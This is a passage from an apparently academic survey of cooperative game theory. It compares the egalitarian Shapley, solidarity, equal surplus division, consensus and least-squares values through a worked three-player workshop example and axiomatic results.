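1. Each player offers a bid to every other player. The player whose bids exceed the bids received by the largest amount becomes the proposer and pays those bids. Chance decides ties.
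2. The proposer offers each of the others a further payment. If they all accept, the proposer keeps the rest of v(N).
3. If anyone refuses, the talks continue with probability c. The proposer then leaves with its stand-alone worth, and the others repeat the procedure without any further risk of breakdown. With probability 1 − c the talks collapse at once, and everyone gets 0 apart from the bids already paid.

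When c = 1/2 in the workshop, the owner and the salesman have an even chance of continuing as a pair if player 3 proposes and someone refuses. As a pair they would get 21 and 9, so they accept 10.5 and 4.5, and player 3 keeps 15. The table gives the payoffs before bids for each possible proposer.

| Proposer | Owner | Salesman | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Salesman | 6 | 24 | 0 |
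| Player 3 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Average | 15.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

Being the proposer is valuable, so the players bid for it until they no longer care who wins. The owner bids 9.5 to the salesman and 5 to player 3. The salesman bids 9.5 to the owner and 5 to player 3. Player 3 bids 5 to each of the others. Whoever wins, the final payoffs are 15.5 for the owner, 9.5 for the salesman and 5 for player 3, as in the mixture with c = 1/2.

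The theorem holds for risk-neutral players if v(N) is at least 0 and every player adds at least their stand-alone worth to any coalition they join. The result gets closer to equal division as a breakdown becomes more likely. When a refusal is certain to end the talks, any proposer can keep the full 30, so the right to propose is worth the same to everyone.

The procedure's weak point is that the owner gets 0 after a breakdown, although nothing obvious stops her from going back to her workshop and earning 12. If a breakdown instead left all players with their stand-alone worths, the procedure would lead to a mixture of the Shapley value and ES. With c = 0, the workshop payoffs would be 18, 6 and 6. The procedure therefore supports equal division only where a breakdown also destroys everyone's alternatives.

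### Choosing c

The axioms that lead to the egalitarian Shapley values do not determine c, so player 3 could still get anything from 0 to 10. A further axiom can determine c, but the obvious candidates allow only an extreme value. Covariance requires c = 1, and the nullifying player axiom requires c = 0.

Joosten's axiom directly specifies that a null player gets the fraction 1 − c of an equal share, and Feys proves uniqueness for every real value of this fraction. If c isn't 0, the proof subtracts 1 − c times equal division from the rule and divides the result by c. The resulting rule satisfies Shapley's four axioms, so it must be the Shapley value. The theorem is correct, but its axiom already includes c, the number we were looking for.

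A judgement about one very simple game can determine c for all games. *Redistribution to the less productive* (2020) looks at games in which one player produces everything. If that player earns 90 in a group of three, each of the others gets 30(1 − c), so someone who thinks the others should get 10 each must choose c = 2/3.

In a two-player game, a mixture that puts weight c on the Shapley value gives each player the fraction c of its stand-alone worth and divides the rest equally. Van den Brink and colleagues extend this rule to larger games with a reduced game that Sobolev introduced in 1973. When player j leaves an n-player game with payoff xⱼ, the worth of a remaining coalition of size s is its expected earnings if it works with j and pays j xⱼ with probability s/(n − 1), and works without j otherwise.

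With c = 1/2, for example, player 3 leaves the workshop with 5. The owner alone is then worth (1/2)·(12 − 5) + (1/2)·12 = 9.5, the salesman alone −2.5, and the two together 25. The two-player rule again gives them 15.5 and 9.5. All egalitarian Shapley values are consistent in this sense, and this consistency and the two-player rule together determine the value for games with more players.

But the extension depends on the reduced game, which specifies how departed players cooperate. With Hart and Mas-Colell's version, the same two-player rule leads to the discounted Shapley value, which gives (14.5, 10, 5.5) here.

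One might also treat c as a policy choice, like a tax rate. Van den Brink and colleagues suggest that planners could decide how monotonic they want a rule to be. Experiments can show which divisions people choose, though a common choice isn't necessarily fair. But a fixed c can't guarantee a fixed minimum income. With c = 1/2, player 3 gets 5 from a total of 30 but only 2 from a total of 12. To guarantee 5 in both cases, c would have to change with the total, so the rule would no longer be linear.

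If players are free to leave, the choice of c is more limited. The owner earns 12 alone, so she has a reason to stay only if 10 + 11c is at least 12, which requires c ≥ 2/11. She and the salesman can earn the full 30 without player 3, but every mixture with c below 1 gives the two of them less than that. A payment to player 3 therefore needs either the consent of the other two or a way to enforce it, such as a tax or a prior agreement.

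## The solidarity value

*A solidarity value for n-person transferable utility games* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) defines the solidarity value by replacing a player's own marginal contribution to a coalition in Shapley's formula with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members. Null players therefore receive part of what their partners contribute to each coalition, whereas an egalitarian Shapley value gives them a fixed fraction of an equal share of the total.

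### Averaging the contributions

For a coalition S with s members, this average is

A(S) = (1/s) · the sum over all k in S of [v(S) − v(S without k)],

and the solidarity value pays player i

Solᵢ(v) = the sum over all S that contain i of [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] · A(S).

In the workshop game, only four coalitions have an average other than 0.

| Coalition | Owner contributes | Salesman contributes | Player 3 contributes | Average | Factor |
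|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 12 | – | – | 12 | 1/3 |
| {1, 2} | 30 | 18 | – | 24 | 1/6 |
| {1, 3} | 12 | – | 0 | 6 | 1/6 |
| N | 30 | 18 | 0 | 16 | 1/3 |

Each player adds up the averages of its own coalitions, multiplied by the factors:

- Owner: 12/3 + 24/6 + 6/6 + 16/3 = 43/3
- Salesman: 24/6 + 16/3 = 28/3
- Player 3: 6/6 + 16/3 = 19/3

The weights b(t) = 1/(t + 1), which we found earlier from newcomers' shares, also follow from this definition. For a member of a coalition T of size t < n, v(T) has coefficient 1 in A(T) and −1/(t + 1) in the average of each of the n − t coalitions formed by adding one player to T. After each average is multiplied by its factor, the negative terms cancel t/(t + 1) of the positive term, leaving 1/(t + 1) of it.

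Calvo and Gutiérrez (2012), in *Weighted Solidarity Values*, trace the rule to a 1990 article by Yves Sprumont, which predates the name "solidarity value". Sprumont defined the rule recursively. Each member of S gets A(S)/s, plus 1/s times the sum of what it would get in each coalition formed by removing one other member from S. He wanted a rule under which nobody loses when the group grows, and he proved that this rule has that property if the averages A(S) never fall as coalitions grow. The workshop doesn't meet this condition, because A({1}) is 12 but A({1, 3}) is 6. As a result, the owner gets 12 alone but only 9 in a partnership with player 3.

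### Who pays whom

The solidarity value differs from the Shapley value because each member of a coalition receives the members' average contribution instead of its own. When the owner and player 3 are together, she contributes 12 and he contributes nothing, so she passes him 6, which counts for 1 after the factor of 1/6. She passes the salesman the same amount in {1, 2}. In the whole group, after weighting, the owner gives up 14/3 and the salesman gives up 2/3, all of it to player 3. Compared with the Shapley value, the owner loses 20/3 in total, the salesman gains 1/3 and player 3 gains 19/3.

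The salesman seems to do slightly better under the solidarity value than under the Shapley value, but adding player 3 still lowers his payoff from 12 to 9.33 and the owner's from 18 to 14.33. Under the Shapley value, adding a null player leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

*Recursive and bargaining values* (Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, 2021) compares how much any two players, i and j, affect each other's payoffs. Under the solidarity value, the amount j's presence adds to i's payoff, minus the amount i's presence adds to j's, is always 1/n of the difference between j's and i's marginal contributions to the whole group. Together with efficiency, this condition characterizes the solidarity value. Under the Shapley value, the two effects are always equal. In the example, the owner's presence raises player 3's payoff by 19/3, while player 3's presence lowers the owner's by 11/3. The difference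 between these effects is 10, which is a third of the 30 by which the owner's marginal contribution exceeds player 3's.

The transfers grow with the number of players. If one player produces everything and the others are null, the producer keeps the fraction

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n

of the total. The next table assumes that the producer earns 100.

| Players | Producer keeps | Each null player gets | All null players get |
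|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 61.1 | 19.4 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 45.7 | 13.6 | 54.3 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 7.9 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 94.8 |

In a group of 100 with only one producer, the solidarity value gives the producer more than five times as much as anyone else, but each null player gets almost 1/100 of the total. The producer therefore loses nearly everything they produce, although the same rule seems moderate in a small group.

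### Average-null players

A player is average-null if A(S), the average marginal contribution of the members of S, is 0 for every coalition S that contains the player. Each such coalition earns exactly the average of what it would earn after losing one of its members. Nowak and Radzik proved that the solidarity value is the only efficient, additive and symmetric value that gives every average-null player 0.

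Chameni Nembua's proof for general shares extends theirs. When the shares are 1/s, it uses a game g_A for each coalition A. If A has size a, then in g_A a coalition of size s earns 1/C(s, a) if it contains A, and 0 otherwise. Players outside A are average-null and get 0, so in the game c·g_A each member of A gets c/[a·C(n, a)]. As in Shapley's proof, every game is a sum of such games.

Bora, Borkotokey and Kakoty (2026), in *A Dividend-Based Approach to the Solidarity Value*, prove that the coefficient of g_A in any game is simply A's average marginal contribution. For the workshop,

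v = 12·g₁ + 24·g₁₂ + 6·g₁₃ + 16·g_N.

As in Young's theorem, the solidarity value can be characterized without assuming additivity. Suppose a player's payoff may depend only on the average contributions of the coalitions it belongs to. The proof writes the game as a sum of pieces, one for each coalition involved, and uses induction on the number of pieces. Removing the piece for a coalition A doesn't change the payoffs of players outside A. Players who belong to every coalition in the sum are interchangeable, so they share the remainder equally. The solidarity value is therefore the only efficient and symmetric value that meets this condition.

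Bora and colleagues state a similar theorem without symmetry, but it fails for three players. A rule meets all their conditions if it slightly favours player 1 when dividing the piece for {1, 2}, player 2 when dividing the piece for {2, 3} and player 3 when dividing the piece for {1, 3}, with the same bias each time.

The axiom is odd as a principle of fairness. Take 12·g₁, in which player 1 earns 12 alone, 6 with either of the others and 4 with both. Players 2 and 3 earn nothing without player 1 and reduce what player 1 earns when they join. They are average-null, so the solidarity value gives them 0 and player 1 gets the remaining 4. The Shapley value gives them −5/3 each because of the losses they cause. Sparing them this penalty may be kind, but it's a different principle from supporting people who contribute nothing, and the axiom doesn't refer to ordinary null players.

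### When any player may drop out

The same payoffs can result from bargaining among selfish players under a procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell designed in 1996. A randomly chosen player proposes how to divide the worth of the coalition of remaining players. If all accept, the game ends. If anyone refuses, either bargaining continues with the same players or one player leaves with nothing and the others start again.

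If only the proposer can leave after a breakdown, the expected payoffs are the Shapley value. Calvo Ramón's *Random Marginal and Random Removal values* instead makes every player equally likely to be removed, and obtains the solidarity value.

Suppose every refusal in the workshop leads to a breakdown. If player 3 leaves, the owner and the salesman expect 18 and 12 from the talks that follow. If the salesman leaves, the owner expects 9 and player 3 expects 3. If the owner leaves, the other two expect nothing. Before chance decides who leaves, the owner, the salesman and player 3 therefore expect 9, 4 and 1. A proposer must offer the other two these amounts and can keep the rest of the 30.

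| Proposer | Owner | Salesman | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Salesman | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 9 | 4 | 17 |
| Average | 43/3 | 28/3 | 19/3 |

Player 3 can keep 17 because refusing his offer might remove the owner or the salesman. If a refusal could remove only him, the other two would lose nothing by refusing, so he would have to offer them the full 30.

Calvo and Gutiérrez-López extend this to other rules. Let α(s) be the probability that a breakdown among s players removes the proposer, and suppose the other players are equally likely to be removed. In monotone games, the expected payoffs are those of the LES value in which newcomers keep the share α(s). The solidarity value, where this share is 1/s, therefore corresponds to all players being equally at risk, while equal division corresponds to the proposer never being at risk.

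The result also depends on how delay affects the value of an agreement. If each round of talks reduces that value by a fixed percentage, and breakdowns become very rare, all these procedures lead to equal division.

Calvo and Gutiérrez see an advantage in explaining generous outcomes without assuming that people are generous. But their explanation makes the transfers depend on bargaining power. Suppose two players can each earn 10 alone and 20 together, and they are equally likely to propose. If one is twice as likely as the other to drop out, that player gets 8.33 and the other gets 11.67. The transfer goes from the more vulnerable player to the less vulnerable one, which is hard to describe as solidarity.

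### Sharing a player's own earnings

Because the solidarity value violates covariance, players share even the income they could earn without cooperating. If two players together earn only the sum of what each would earn alone, the richer one gives the poorer one a quarter of the difference. If they keep applying the rule to the resulting incomes, those incomes approach equality.

Whether this is reasonable depends on what the stand-alone worth means. Calvo and Gutiérrez give the example of two creditors who each claim the whole of a bankrupt estate worth 1. Each creditor has a stand-alone worth of 1, because either would get the whole estate if the other disappeared. Neither can secure this amount while the other is present, so neither has much reason to object to sharing it. Sharing is also the purpose of the rule when people agree on it as insurance before they know how much each will earn.

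The owner's 12 should be treated differently if she can always go back to her workshop and earn it. In the bargaining model, a player who leaves gets nothing, and Calvo and Gutiérrez accept that earnings a player can guarantee should first be set to zero. If we pay the owner her 12 and apply the solidarity value to the remaining 18, the payoffs are 19, 7 and 4. This rule is also an LES value, with weights 5/3 and 1/3 for three players, and it satisfies covariance. But because one weight is above 1, it can give a null player a negative payoff in a monotone game.

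Another problem is that the solidarity value can lower the payoff of the player who already has the lowest Shapley payoff. Suppose player 1 earns nothing alone, players 2 and 3 earn 18 each alone and 36 together, player 1 earns 51 with either of them, and all three earn 90. The Shapley value gives 29 to player 1 and 30.5 to each of the others. The solidarity value gives 28.67 to player 1 and 30.67 to each of the others. Player 1 gets less because it is weak alone but strong in a pair, and the solidarity value reduces the weight of pairs more than that of single players. A mixture of the Shapley value and equal division can't do this, since it moves every payoff towards the average.

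### A class between the Shapley value and equal division

Kamijo and Kongo (2012), in *Whose deletion does not affect your payoff?*, compare rules by which player can leave without affecting the others' payoffs. This is a null player under the Shapley value. Under the solidarity value, the player must add v(S)/(s + 1) to every coalition S of s others. Player 3 would have to add this much in the workshop for the other two not to lose by his presence. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013), in *Preserving or removing special players*, report that Kamijo and Kongo call such a player quasi-proportional.

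For player 3, this means raising what the owner earns alone from 12 to 18 and what she earns with the salesman from 30 to 40. The owner then gets 18, the salesman gets 12, and player 3 gets the 10 he adds to the group. If he added only 5 to every coalition he joined, the owner and the salesman would together get about 4.4 less than without him, so they would have a reason to turn away a useful worker.

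Casajus and Huettner (2014), in *On a class of solidarity values*, build a one-parameter family in which each rule has its own type of player who can leave in this way. The weights, which follow from a formula given by Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, are

b(s) = (1 − ξ)/[(s − 1)ξ + 1] for s < n,

where ξ lies between 0 and 1. The player who can leave without affecting the others adds the fraction ξ/[(s − 1)ξ + 1] of what the s others earn. The solidarity value is the midpoint, ξ = 1/2.

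| ξ | Must add to a pair's worth | Owner | Salesman | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Shapley value) | nothing | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 17.2 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| 1/2 (solidarity value) | 1/3 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| 3/4 | 3/7 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| 1 (ED) | 1/2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The family has only one parameter because the condition must hold in groups of every size, so choosing b(1) determines b(2), b(3), and so on. For every ξ above 0, the weights fall towards 0 as coalitions grow, and Casajus and Huettner show that all these rules approach equal division in large groups, though more slowly when ξ is smaller.

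Another family, the egalitarian solidarity values, mixes the solidarity value with equal division. Its weights are θ/(s + 1), with θ between 0 and 1, so it contains only rules at least as egalitarian as the solidarity value.

### The same payment to player 3

With two players, the solidarity value is the egalitarian Shapley value with c = 1/2, but with three or more it is not an egalitarian Shapley value for any c. To compare the two rules in the workshop, we set c = 11/30 so that player 3 gets 19/3 under both.

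| Rule | Owner | Salesman | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidarity value | 14.33 | 9.33 | 6.33 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value, c = 11/30 | 14.03 | 9.63 | 6.33 |

The difference of 0.3 between the owner and the salesman comes from the weights. The solidarity value weights single players by 1/2 and pairs by 1/3, while the mixture weights both by 11/30, so the owner's ability to earn 12 alone counts for more under the solidarity value.

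The solidarity value and the mixture give player 3 different payments once the source of the 30 changes. If the owner could earn all of it alone, the solidarity value would give player 3 only 5.83. If she and the salesman could earn it only together, he would get 6.67. The mixture gives him 6.33 in both cases. If player 3's claim rests on membership of the group, it is hard to see why he should get less when the owner can earn the 30 alone.

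These differences are minor in small groups, consistent with the R² of 99.6% for four players. They become large when many null players join a single producer. With c = 11/30, a producer who makes 100 keeps 43 in a group of ten, 37.3 in a group of 100, and never less than 36.7 in a group of any size. Under the solidarity value, the same producer keeps 29.3 in a group of ten and 5.2 in a group of 100.

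## Equal surplus division and its relatives

The solidarity value makes players share even the income that each could earn alone. Equal surplus division (ES) leaves this income with the players who earn it and shares only the rest:

ESᵢ(v) = v({i}) + (1/n) · [v(N) − the sum of v({j}) over all players j].

In the workshop game, the payoffs are 18, 6 and 6.

### Two places to start

Many articles call ES the CIS value, after the "center of the imputation set". An imputation is a division of v(N) that gives every player at least its stand-alone worth. In the workshop, ES is the average of the three extreme imputations, (30, 0, 0), (12, 18, 0) and (12, 0, 18), each of which gives the whole surplus of 18 to one player.

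The weights follow from the formula that starts from equal division. Let V be the sum of the stand-alone worths. Player i's stand-alone worth exceeds the mean of the others' by

Dᵢ(1) = v({i}) − [V − v({i})]/(n − 1) = [n/(n − 1)] · [v({i}) − V/n].

Equal surplus division (ES) gives player i the amount v(N)/n + v({i}) − V/n, where V is the sum of all players' stand-alone worths. This equals v(N)/n + (1/n)·(n − 1)·Dᵢ(1), where Dᵢ(1) is v({i}) minus the average stand-alone worth of the other players. So b(1) = n − 1, and b(s) = 0 for 1 < s < n.

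The ENSC value starts from mᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i), the amount the whole group would lose if player i left:

ENSCᵢ(v) = mᵢ + (1/n) · [v(N) − the sum of mⱼ over all players j].

Let wᵢ be v(N without i) and W the sum of these worths. The payoff simplifies to v(N)/n + W/n − wᵢ. The coalitions of size n − 1 that contain i have a mean worth of (W − wᵢ)/(n − 1), and the only one without i is worth wᵢ. Hence Dᵢ(n − 1) = [n/(n − 1)] · [W/n − wᵢ], so b(n − 1) = n − 1 and b is 0 for all smaller sizes.

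These are the weights of ES in reverse order, so the two rules are dual, meaning that each gives the same payoffs in v as the other gives in the dual game v*.

Funaki and colleagues place both rules in a series that Dragan introduced in 1992, with ES first and the ENSC value last. Each rule in the series gives one coalition size the weight n − 1 and the other sizes below n the weight 0. The average of all n − 1 rules gives every size below n the weight 1, so it is the Shapley value. With three players, the series contains only ES and the ENSC value. In the workshop example, the Shapley payoffs of (21, 9, 0) are therefore halfway between the ES payoffs of (18, 6, 6) and the ENSC payoffs of (24, 12, −6).

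Rules like the ENSC value come from practical cost allocation. In the 1930s, economists at the Tennessee Valley Authority had to divide the cost of dams that served power generation, shipping and flood control. One approach charges each purpose its separable cost, the amount saved by leaving that purpose out, and divides the nonseparable remainder. Suppose a dam costs 100, but only 60 without power, 80 without shipping and 90 without flood control. The separable costs are 40, 20 and 10. Dividing the other 30 equally, as the ENSC value does, gives charges of 50, 30 and 20.

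### The consensus value

The consensus value is the average of the Shapley value and ES, so its weights are b(1) = n/2 and b(s) = 1/2 for every other coalition size s below n. Ju, Borm and Ruys (2007) derive it in *The consensus value* from a series of two-sided negotiations. They argue that a newcomer and the existing coalition should split their surplus equally because they create it together.

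The players arrive in random order. The last to arrive negotiates with all the others as a single party. Each side keeps what it can earn alone and gets half of the surplus. The others then divide their share in the same way, starting with the last of them to arrive. In the workshop example, if the salesman arrives last, the owner and player 3 can earn 12 without him. The surplus is 18, so he gets 9 and they get 21. The owner can earn 12 of this alone, so she gets 16.5 and player 3 gets 4.5. The order of the first two players makes no difference here.

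| Last to arrive | Owner | Salesman | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 3 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Salesman | 16.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Owner | 21 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 19.5 | 7.5 | 3 |

Ju and colleagues use axioms to prove that this average always lies halfway between the Shapley value and ES, and they expected a direct proof to be long. The earlier results on newcomers' shares provide a short one. The first step is to subtract every player's stand-alone worth from the game. In the remaining game, a newcomer keeps half of each marginal contribution and the other half goes to earlier arrivals. They split that half unequally, but the split depends on their places in the order, so it doesn't affect the average. All the weights for the remaining game are therefore 1/2, and the average is half the Shapley value plus half of equal division. Adding the stand-alone worths back turns equal division into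 ES.

The main example Ju and colleagues give is a market for gloves. One player has a left glove, each of the others has a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The consensus value gives 1/2 to the owner of the left glove and divides the other 1/2 among the rest. Ju and colleagues find this natural because a pair needs one glove of each kind, but they acknowledge that the result depends on who counts as a player. If a fourth person without any glove joins a three-player market, that person gets 1/8 and the share of the left glove's owner falls to 11/24.

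### Securing what each player can earn alone

The case for ES is that it gives each player at least their stand-alone worth whenever v(N) is at least the sum of these worths. *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (2025) treats the stand-alone worths as a natural lower bound on payoffs. Van den Brink and Funaki proved in *Axiomatizations of a Class of Equal Surplus Sharing Solutions for TU-Games* (2009) that ES is the only LES value that respects this bound in every such game.

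To see why, suppose one coalition T is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, where T has at least two players but not all of them. Each player earns 0 alone, so each must get at least 0. Since the payoffs add up to 0, everyone gets exactly 0. Members of T therefore get the same as outsiders, which requires b(t) = 0 for the size t of T. This leaves only b(1), which must equal n − 1 because a player who produces everything alone must get all of it. The same argument in the dual game shows that the ENSC value is the only LES value that gives each player at least mᵢ whenever v(N) covers the sum of these amounts.

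This theorem is a weaker reason to prefer ES to the Shapley value than it seems. Its test games include some in which T could earn 1 by itself while the whole group earns nothing. If separate coalitions never lose by merging, each of a player's marginal contributions is at least its stand-alone worth, so the Shapley value also satisfies the lower bound. The owner gets 21 under the Shapley value, more than under ES.

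ES differs from other values in such games in how it treats the joint gains. Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide (2024), in *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions*, consider ES reasonable when individual and joint benefits are easy to separate. Van den Brink and Funaki make a related point about wage negotiations. A manager and a firm usually discuss what the manager could earn elsewhere, what the firm would lose without the manager, and what the whole firm earns, but rarely what half of the management team could earn.

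### Pairs, substitutes and negative payoffs

Ignoring intermediate coalitions is also the main objection to ES. ES protects single players but not pairs. The owner and the salesman can earn 30 without player 3, yet ES gives them only 24 together. With ten players, ES uses only 11 of the 1,023 worths, so it gives two players the same amount if they earn the same alone, even if one makes every team better and the other makes no difference to any team.

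One remedy is to take into account which players already belong together. Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide study versions of ES for players in fixed unions, which differ in which surplus is shared equally and among whom. Suppose the owner and the salesman form a union and player 3 stays alone. One version divides the total between the unions by ES and then splits each union's part equally, which gives payoffs of (15, 15, 0). Another uses ES within the union as well and gives (21, 9, 0). In a third, everyone first keeps their stand-alone worth, and the surplus of 18 is split equally between the two unions, then equally within each, which gives (16.5, 4.5, 9).

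ES can even give a negative payoff to a player who has done nothing. Suppose that in a three-player game, any coalition containing player 1 or player 2 is worth 30, and all others are worth 0. For example, either of them could carry out the same contract, and player 3 can't help. No player ever lowers a coalition's worth, but the stand-alone worths add up to 60, while the whole group earns only 30. ES starts by giving players 1 and 2 their stand-alone worth of 30 each, then subtracts the excess 30 equally from all three players, so player 3 gets −10.

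Player 3's ENSC payoff in the workshop is −6 for the same reason, as the players' contributions to the whole group add up to more than 30. The next table adds a game in which players 1 and 2 earn 30, but only together. This game is the dual of the contract game, so the ES payoffs in each game are the ENSC payoffs in the other.

| Value | Workshop | Player 1 or 2 is enough | Players 1 and 2 are both needed |
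|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 18, 6, 6 | 20, 20, −10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| ENSC value | 24, 12, −6 | 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, −10 |
| Consensus value | 19.5, 7.5, 3 | 17.5, 17.5, −5 | 12.5, 12.5, 5 |
| Shapley value | 21, 9, 0 | 15, 15, 0 | 15, 15, 0 |

The problem is worse for the ENSC value. The ES value gives a null player a negative payoff only when the stand-alone worths add up to more than v(N), which can't happen in a superadditive game. The ENSC value does so whenever the players' marginal contributions to the grand coalition add up to more than v(N), which is common when players need one another.

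Van den Brink and Funaki note that in some applications the intermediate worths contain no extra information. In an airport game, for example, several airlines share a runway, and each group needs only the longest runway any of its members needs, so the stand-alone costs determine all the others. But ES can divide such costs badly. If three airlines need runways that cost 1, 8 and 9, sharing saves them 9 in total. ES gives each airline 3 of this saving, so the first pays −2, meaning it receives 2 from the others. The Shapley value charges it 1/3.

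### Players who prevent cooperation

Casajus and Huettner characterize ES with an axiom about dummifying players. A player is dummifying if every coalition that includes it earns only the sum of its members' stand-alone worths. The axiom requires that such a player receive its stand-alone worth. ES is the only value that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, additivity and equal treatment.

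The proof splits a game into two parts. In the first, each coalition earns the sum of its members' stand-alone worths, so every player is dummifying and gets their stand-alone worth. In the second, each coalition earns its surplus over that sum, and no player earns anything alone. Dummifying players are the same as nullifying players there, so van den Brink's proof for equal division applies, and every player gets an equal share of the whole group's surplus.

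Like the axiom about nullifying players, this axiom places little restriction on how to divide the gains from cooperation. It applies only when some player is dummifying, and the whole group, which includes that player, then has no joint gains. It also lets players prevent cooperation without penalty. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 10 each alone and 30 together, while player 3 earns nothing alone and is dummifying, so the whole group earns 20. ES gives (10, 10, 0), while the Shapley value gives player 3 a payoff of −10/3 because of the lost surplus.

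Casajus and Huettner also characterise ES without additivity. They require that the amount a player gets beyond its stand-alone worth does not fall if the surplus of every coalition containing the player stays the same or rises. ES is again the only value that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and equal treatment. A reader who rejects linearity can therefore still accept ES, but only by agreeing that what others could gain without a player should not affect that player's share of the surplus.

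### Sharing the loss of a contributor

Ferrières (2016), in *Nullified equal loss property and equal division values*, considers a player h who stops contributing, so that every coalition with h earns only what it would earn without h. The nullified equal loss property requires that all the other players' payoffs change by the same amount. With at least three players, the LES values that satisfy it are exactly the combinations of ED and ES.

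To see why from the weights, take a game in which one coalition T is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, and let h be a member of T. If h stops contributing, every coalition is worth 0 and everyone gets 0, so the other members of T and the players outside T must have had equal payoffs before. If T has t players, with 2 ≤ t ≤ n − 1, both groups exist and equality requires b(t) = 0. The property doesn't restrict b(1), because a single-player coalition has no other members. If b(1) = μ(n − 1) and b(s) = 0 for 2 ≤ s ≤ n − 1, the value is μES + (1 − μ)ED.

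Here μ can be any number. Desirability excludes negative μ, and Ferrières excludes μ above 1 by requiring non-negative payoffs in games that are both monotone and superadditive. Even without linearity or symmetry, his property and efficiency together make payoffs depend only on v(N) and the stand-alone worths. If players must also get their stand-alone worths whenever cooperation adds nothing, only ES remains.

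The property is quite demanding as a principle. If the workshop's salesman stops contributing, the total falls from 30 to 12. Under ES, the owner and player 3 lose 6 each. Under the Shapley value, the owner loses 9 and player 3 loses nothing, since he had no part in the salesman's work. Equal losses make sense for a household or a mutual fund, but less so for people who merely share a workshop.

Ferrières applies the mixtures to overuse of a shared resource. Suppose four people fish in a lake. Each unit of effort costs 2, and the catch per unit is worth 12 minus the total effort. Their joint profit is highest, at 25, when the total effort is 5. If each keeps their own catch, as under ES, they fish too much, with a total effort of 8 and a profit of 16. If they divide the catch equally, they fish too little, with a total effort of 2, and the profit is again 16. If they divide 5/7 of the catch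 equally and each keeps the rest of their own, the total effort is 5, which is the best level. In his model, this fraction doesn't depend on the number of people. The example is a good argument for partial pooling, but not for ES in particular, because each group's catch is the sum of its members' catches and the Shapley value would therefore also give everyone their own.

Van den Brink and Funaki characterise the larger class of mixtures of ES, the ENSC value and ED. When a player h becomes indispensable in a game where nobody earns anything alone, so that coalitions without h now earn 0, the other players' payoffs must again all change by the same amount. It follows that if T is the only coalition with a nonzero worth and h is outside it, the members of T and any other outsiders must get the same payoff. This makes b(t) zero for sizes from 2 to n − 2 but leaves b(1) and b(n − 1) free. Desirability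 makes both nonnegative. A further axiom limits their sum to at most n − 1 by requiring that a player who produces everything never get more than v(N) above anyone else.

Within this class, ES and the ENSC value differ in the reduced game for which they are consistent. Suppose player 3 leaves the workshop with its payoff. ES is consistent if the owner and the salesman, when acting alone, must work without player 3. Player 3 takes 6, so the two together are worth 24, while the owner alone is worth 12 and the salesman alone is worth 0. ES again gives them 18 and 6. The ENSC value is consistent if each, when acting alone, can instead work with player 3 and pay its agreed amount. That amount is −6, so the single worths rise to 18 and 6, the pair is worth 36, and the payoffs are again 24 and 12.

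### Different weights for different players

Under a mixture of ES and ED, all players keep the same fraction of their stand-alone worth. The weighted CIS value allows a separate fraction aᵢ, between 0 and 1, for each player. It pays player i aᵢ·v({i}) and divides the rest of v(N) equally. This value is linear and efficient, but it is symmetric only if all the fractions are equal. If two players earn 12 each alone and 30 together, fractions of 1 and 1/2 lead to payoffs of 18 and 12, although the players are interchangeable in the game.

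Shan and Kang (2026), in *Three characterizations of the weighted center of imputations value*, give three sets of axioms for it:

- Every player gets at least aᵢ·v({i}) if v(N) covers these amounts, and any change in v(N) alone affects everyone equally. To see that this is enough, lower v(N) until it only just covers the guarantees. Everyone then gets exactly their guarantee, and restoring v(N) adds the same amount to each payoff.
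- The value is efficient and additive, and interchangeable players get equal amounts beyond their guarantees. A version of the dummifying player axiom uses the guarantees in place of the stand-alone worths.
- The value is efficient and respects comparisons between groups of the same size that have members in common. If one group has at least as much left after paying the guarantees, the common members together get at least as much in that group as in the other.

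The first set assumes neither linearity nor symmetry. With all fractions equal to 1, it gives a theorem about ES that Shan and Kang credit to Calleja and Llerena (2017). Every LES value meets its condition on changes in v(N), because b(n) = 1, so only the guarantee rules out any LES values.

Shan and Kang interpret a player's fraction as a degree of selfishness when the game is about dividing earnings. This is an awkward reason for unequal pay, because the second player in the example above could raise its payoff from 12 to 15 by claiming a fraction of 1. The fractions are easier to defend if they describe something outside the game, such as how certain each player's alternative income is.

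## Least-squares values

Equal surplus division (ES) does not depend on what pairs and other intermediate coalitions earn. A least-squares value takes coalitions of all sizes into account. It consists of the payoffs whose totals for each coalition come closest overall to what the coalitions earn.

### From a best fit to the weights

Let x(S) be the total payoff of the members of S. The difference v(S) − x(S) is the excess of S. If it is positive, the coalition could earn more by itself than its members receive. Give every coalition of size s a weight m(s) ≥ 0, and choose payoffs that add up to v(N) and minimise

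the sum over all S of m(s)·[v(S) − x(S)]²,

where S runs over all coalitions except the empty one and the whole group. This is a weighted regression of the worths on membership, which some estimation methods exploit. The weight m(s) controls how much a poor fit matters, whereas b(s) scales the worth itself.

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition on the total, setting the derivative for xᵢ to zero gives

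2 · the sum over all S that contain i of m(s)·[v(S) − x(S)] = λ.

The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so the weighted excesses of a player's coalitions have the same sum for every player. If we subtract player j's equation from player i's, the coalitions that contain both cancel, which leaves

(xᵢ − xⱼ)·M = the sum over all S without i and j of m(s + 1)·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})],

M = the sum over t = 1, …, n − 1 of m(t)·C(n − 2, t − 1).

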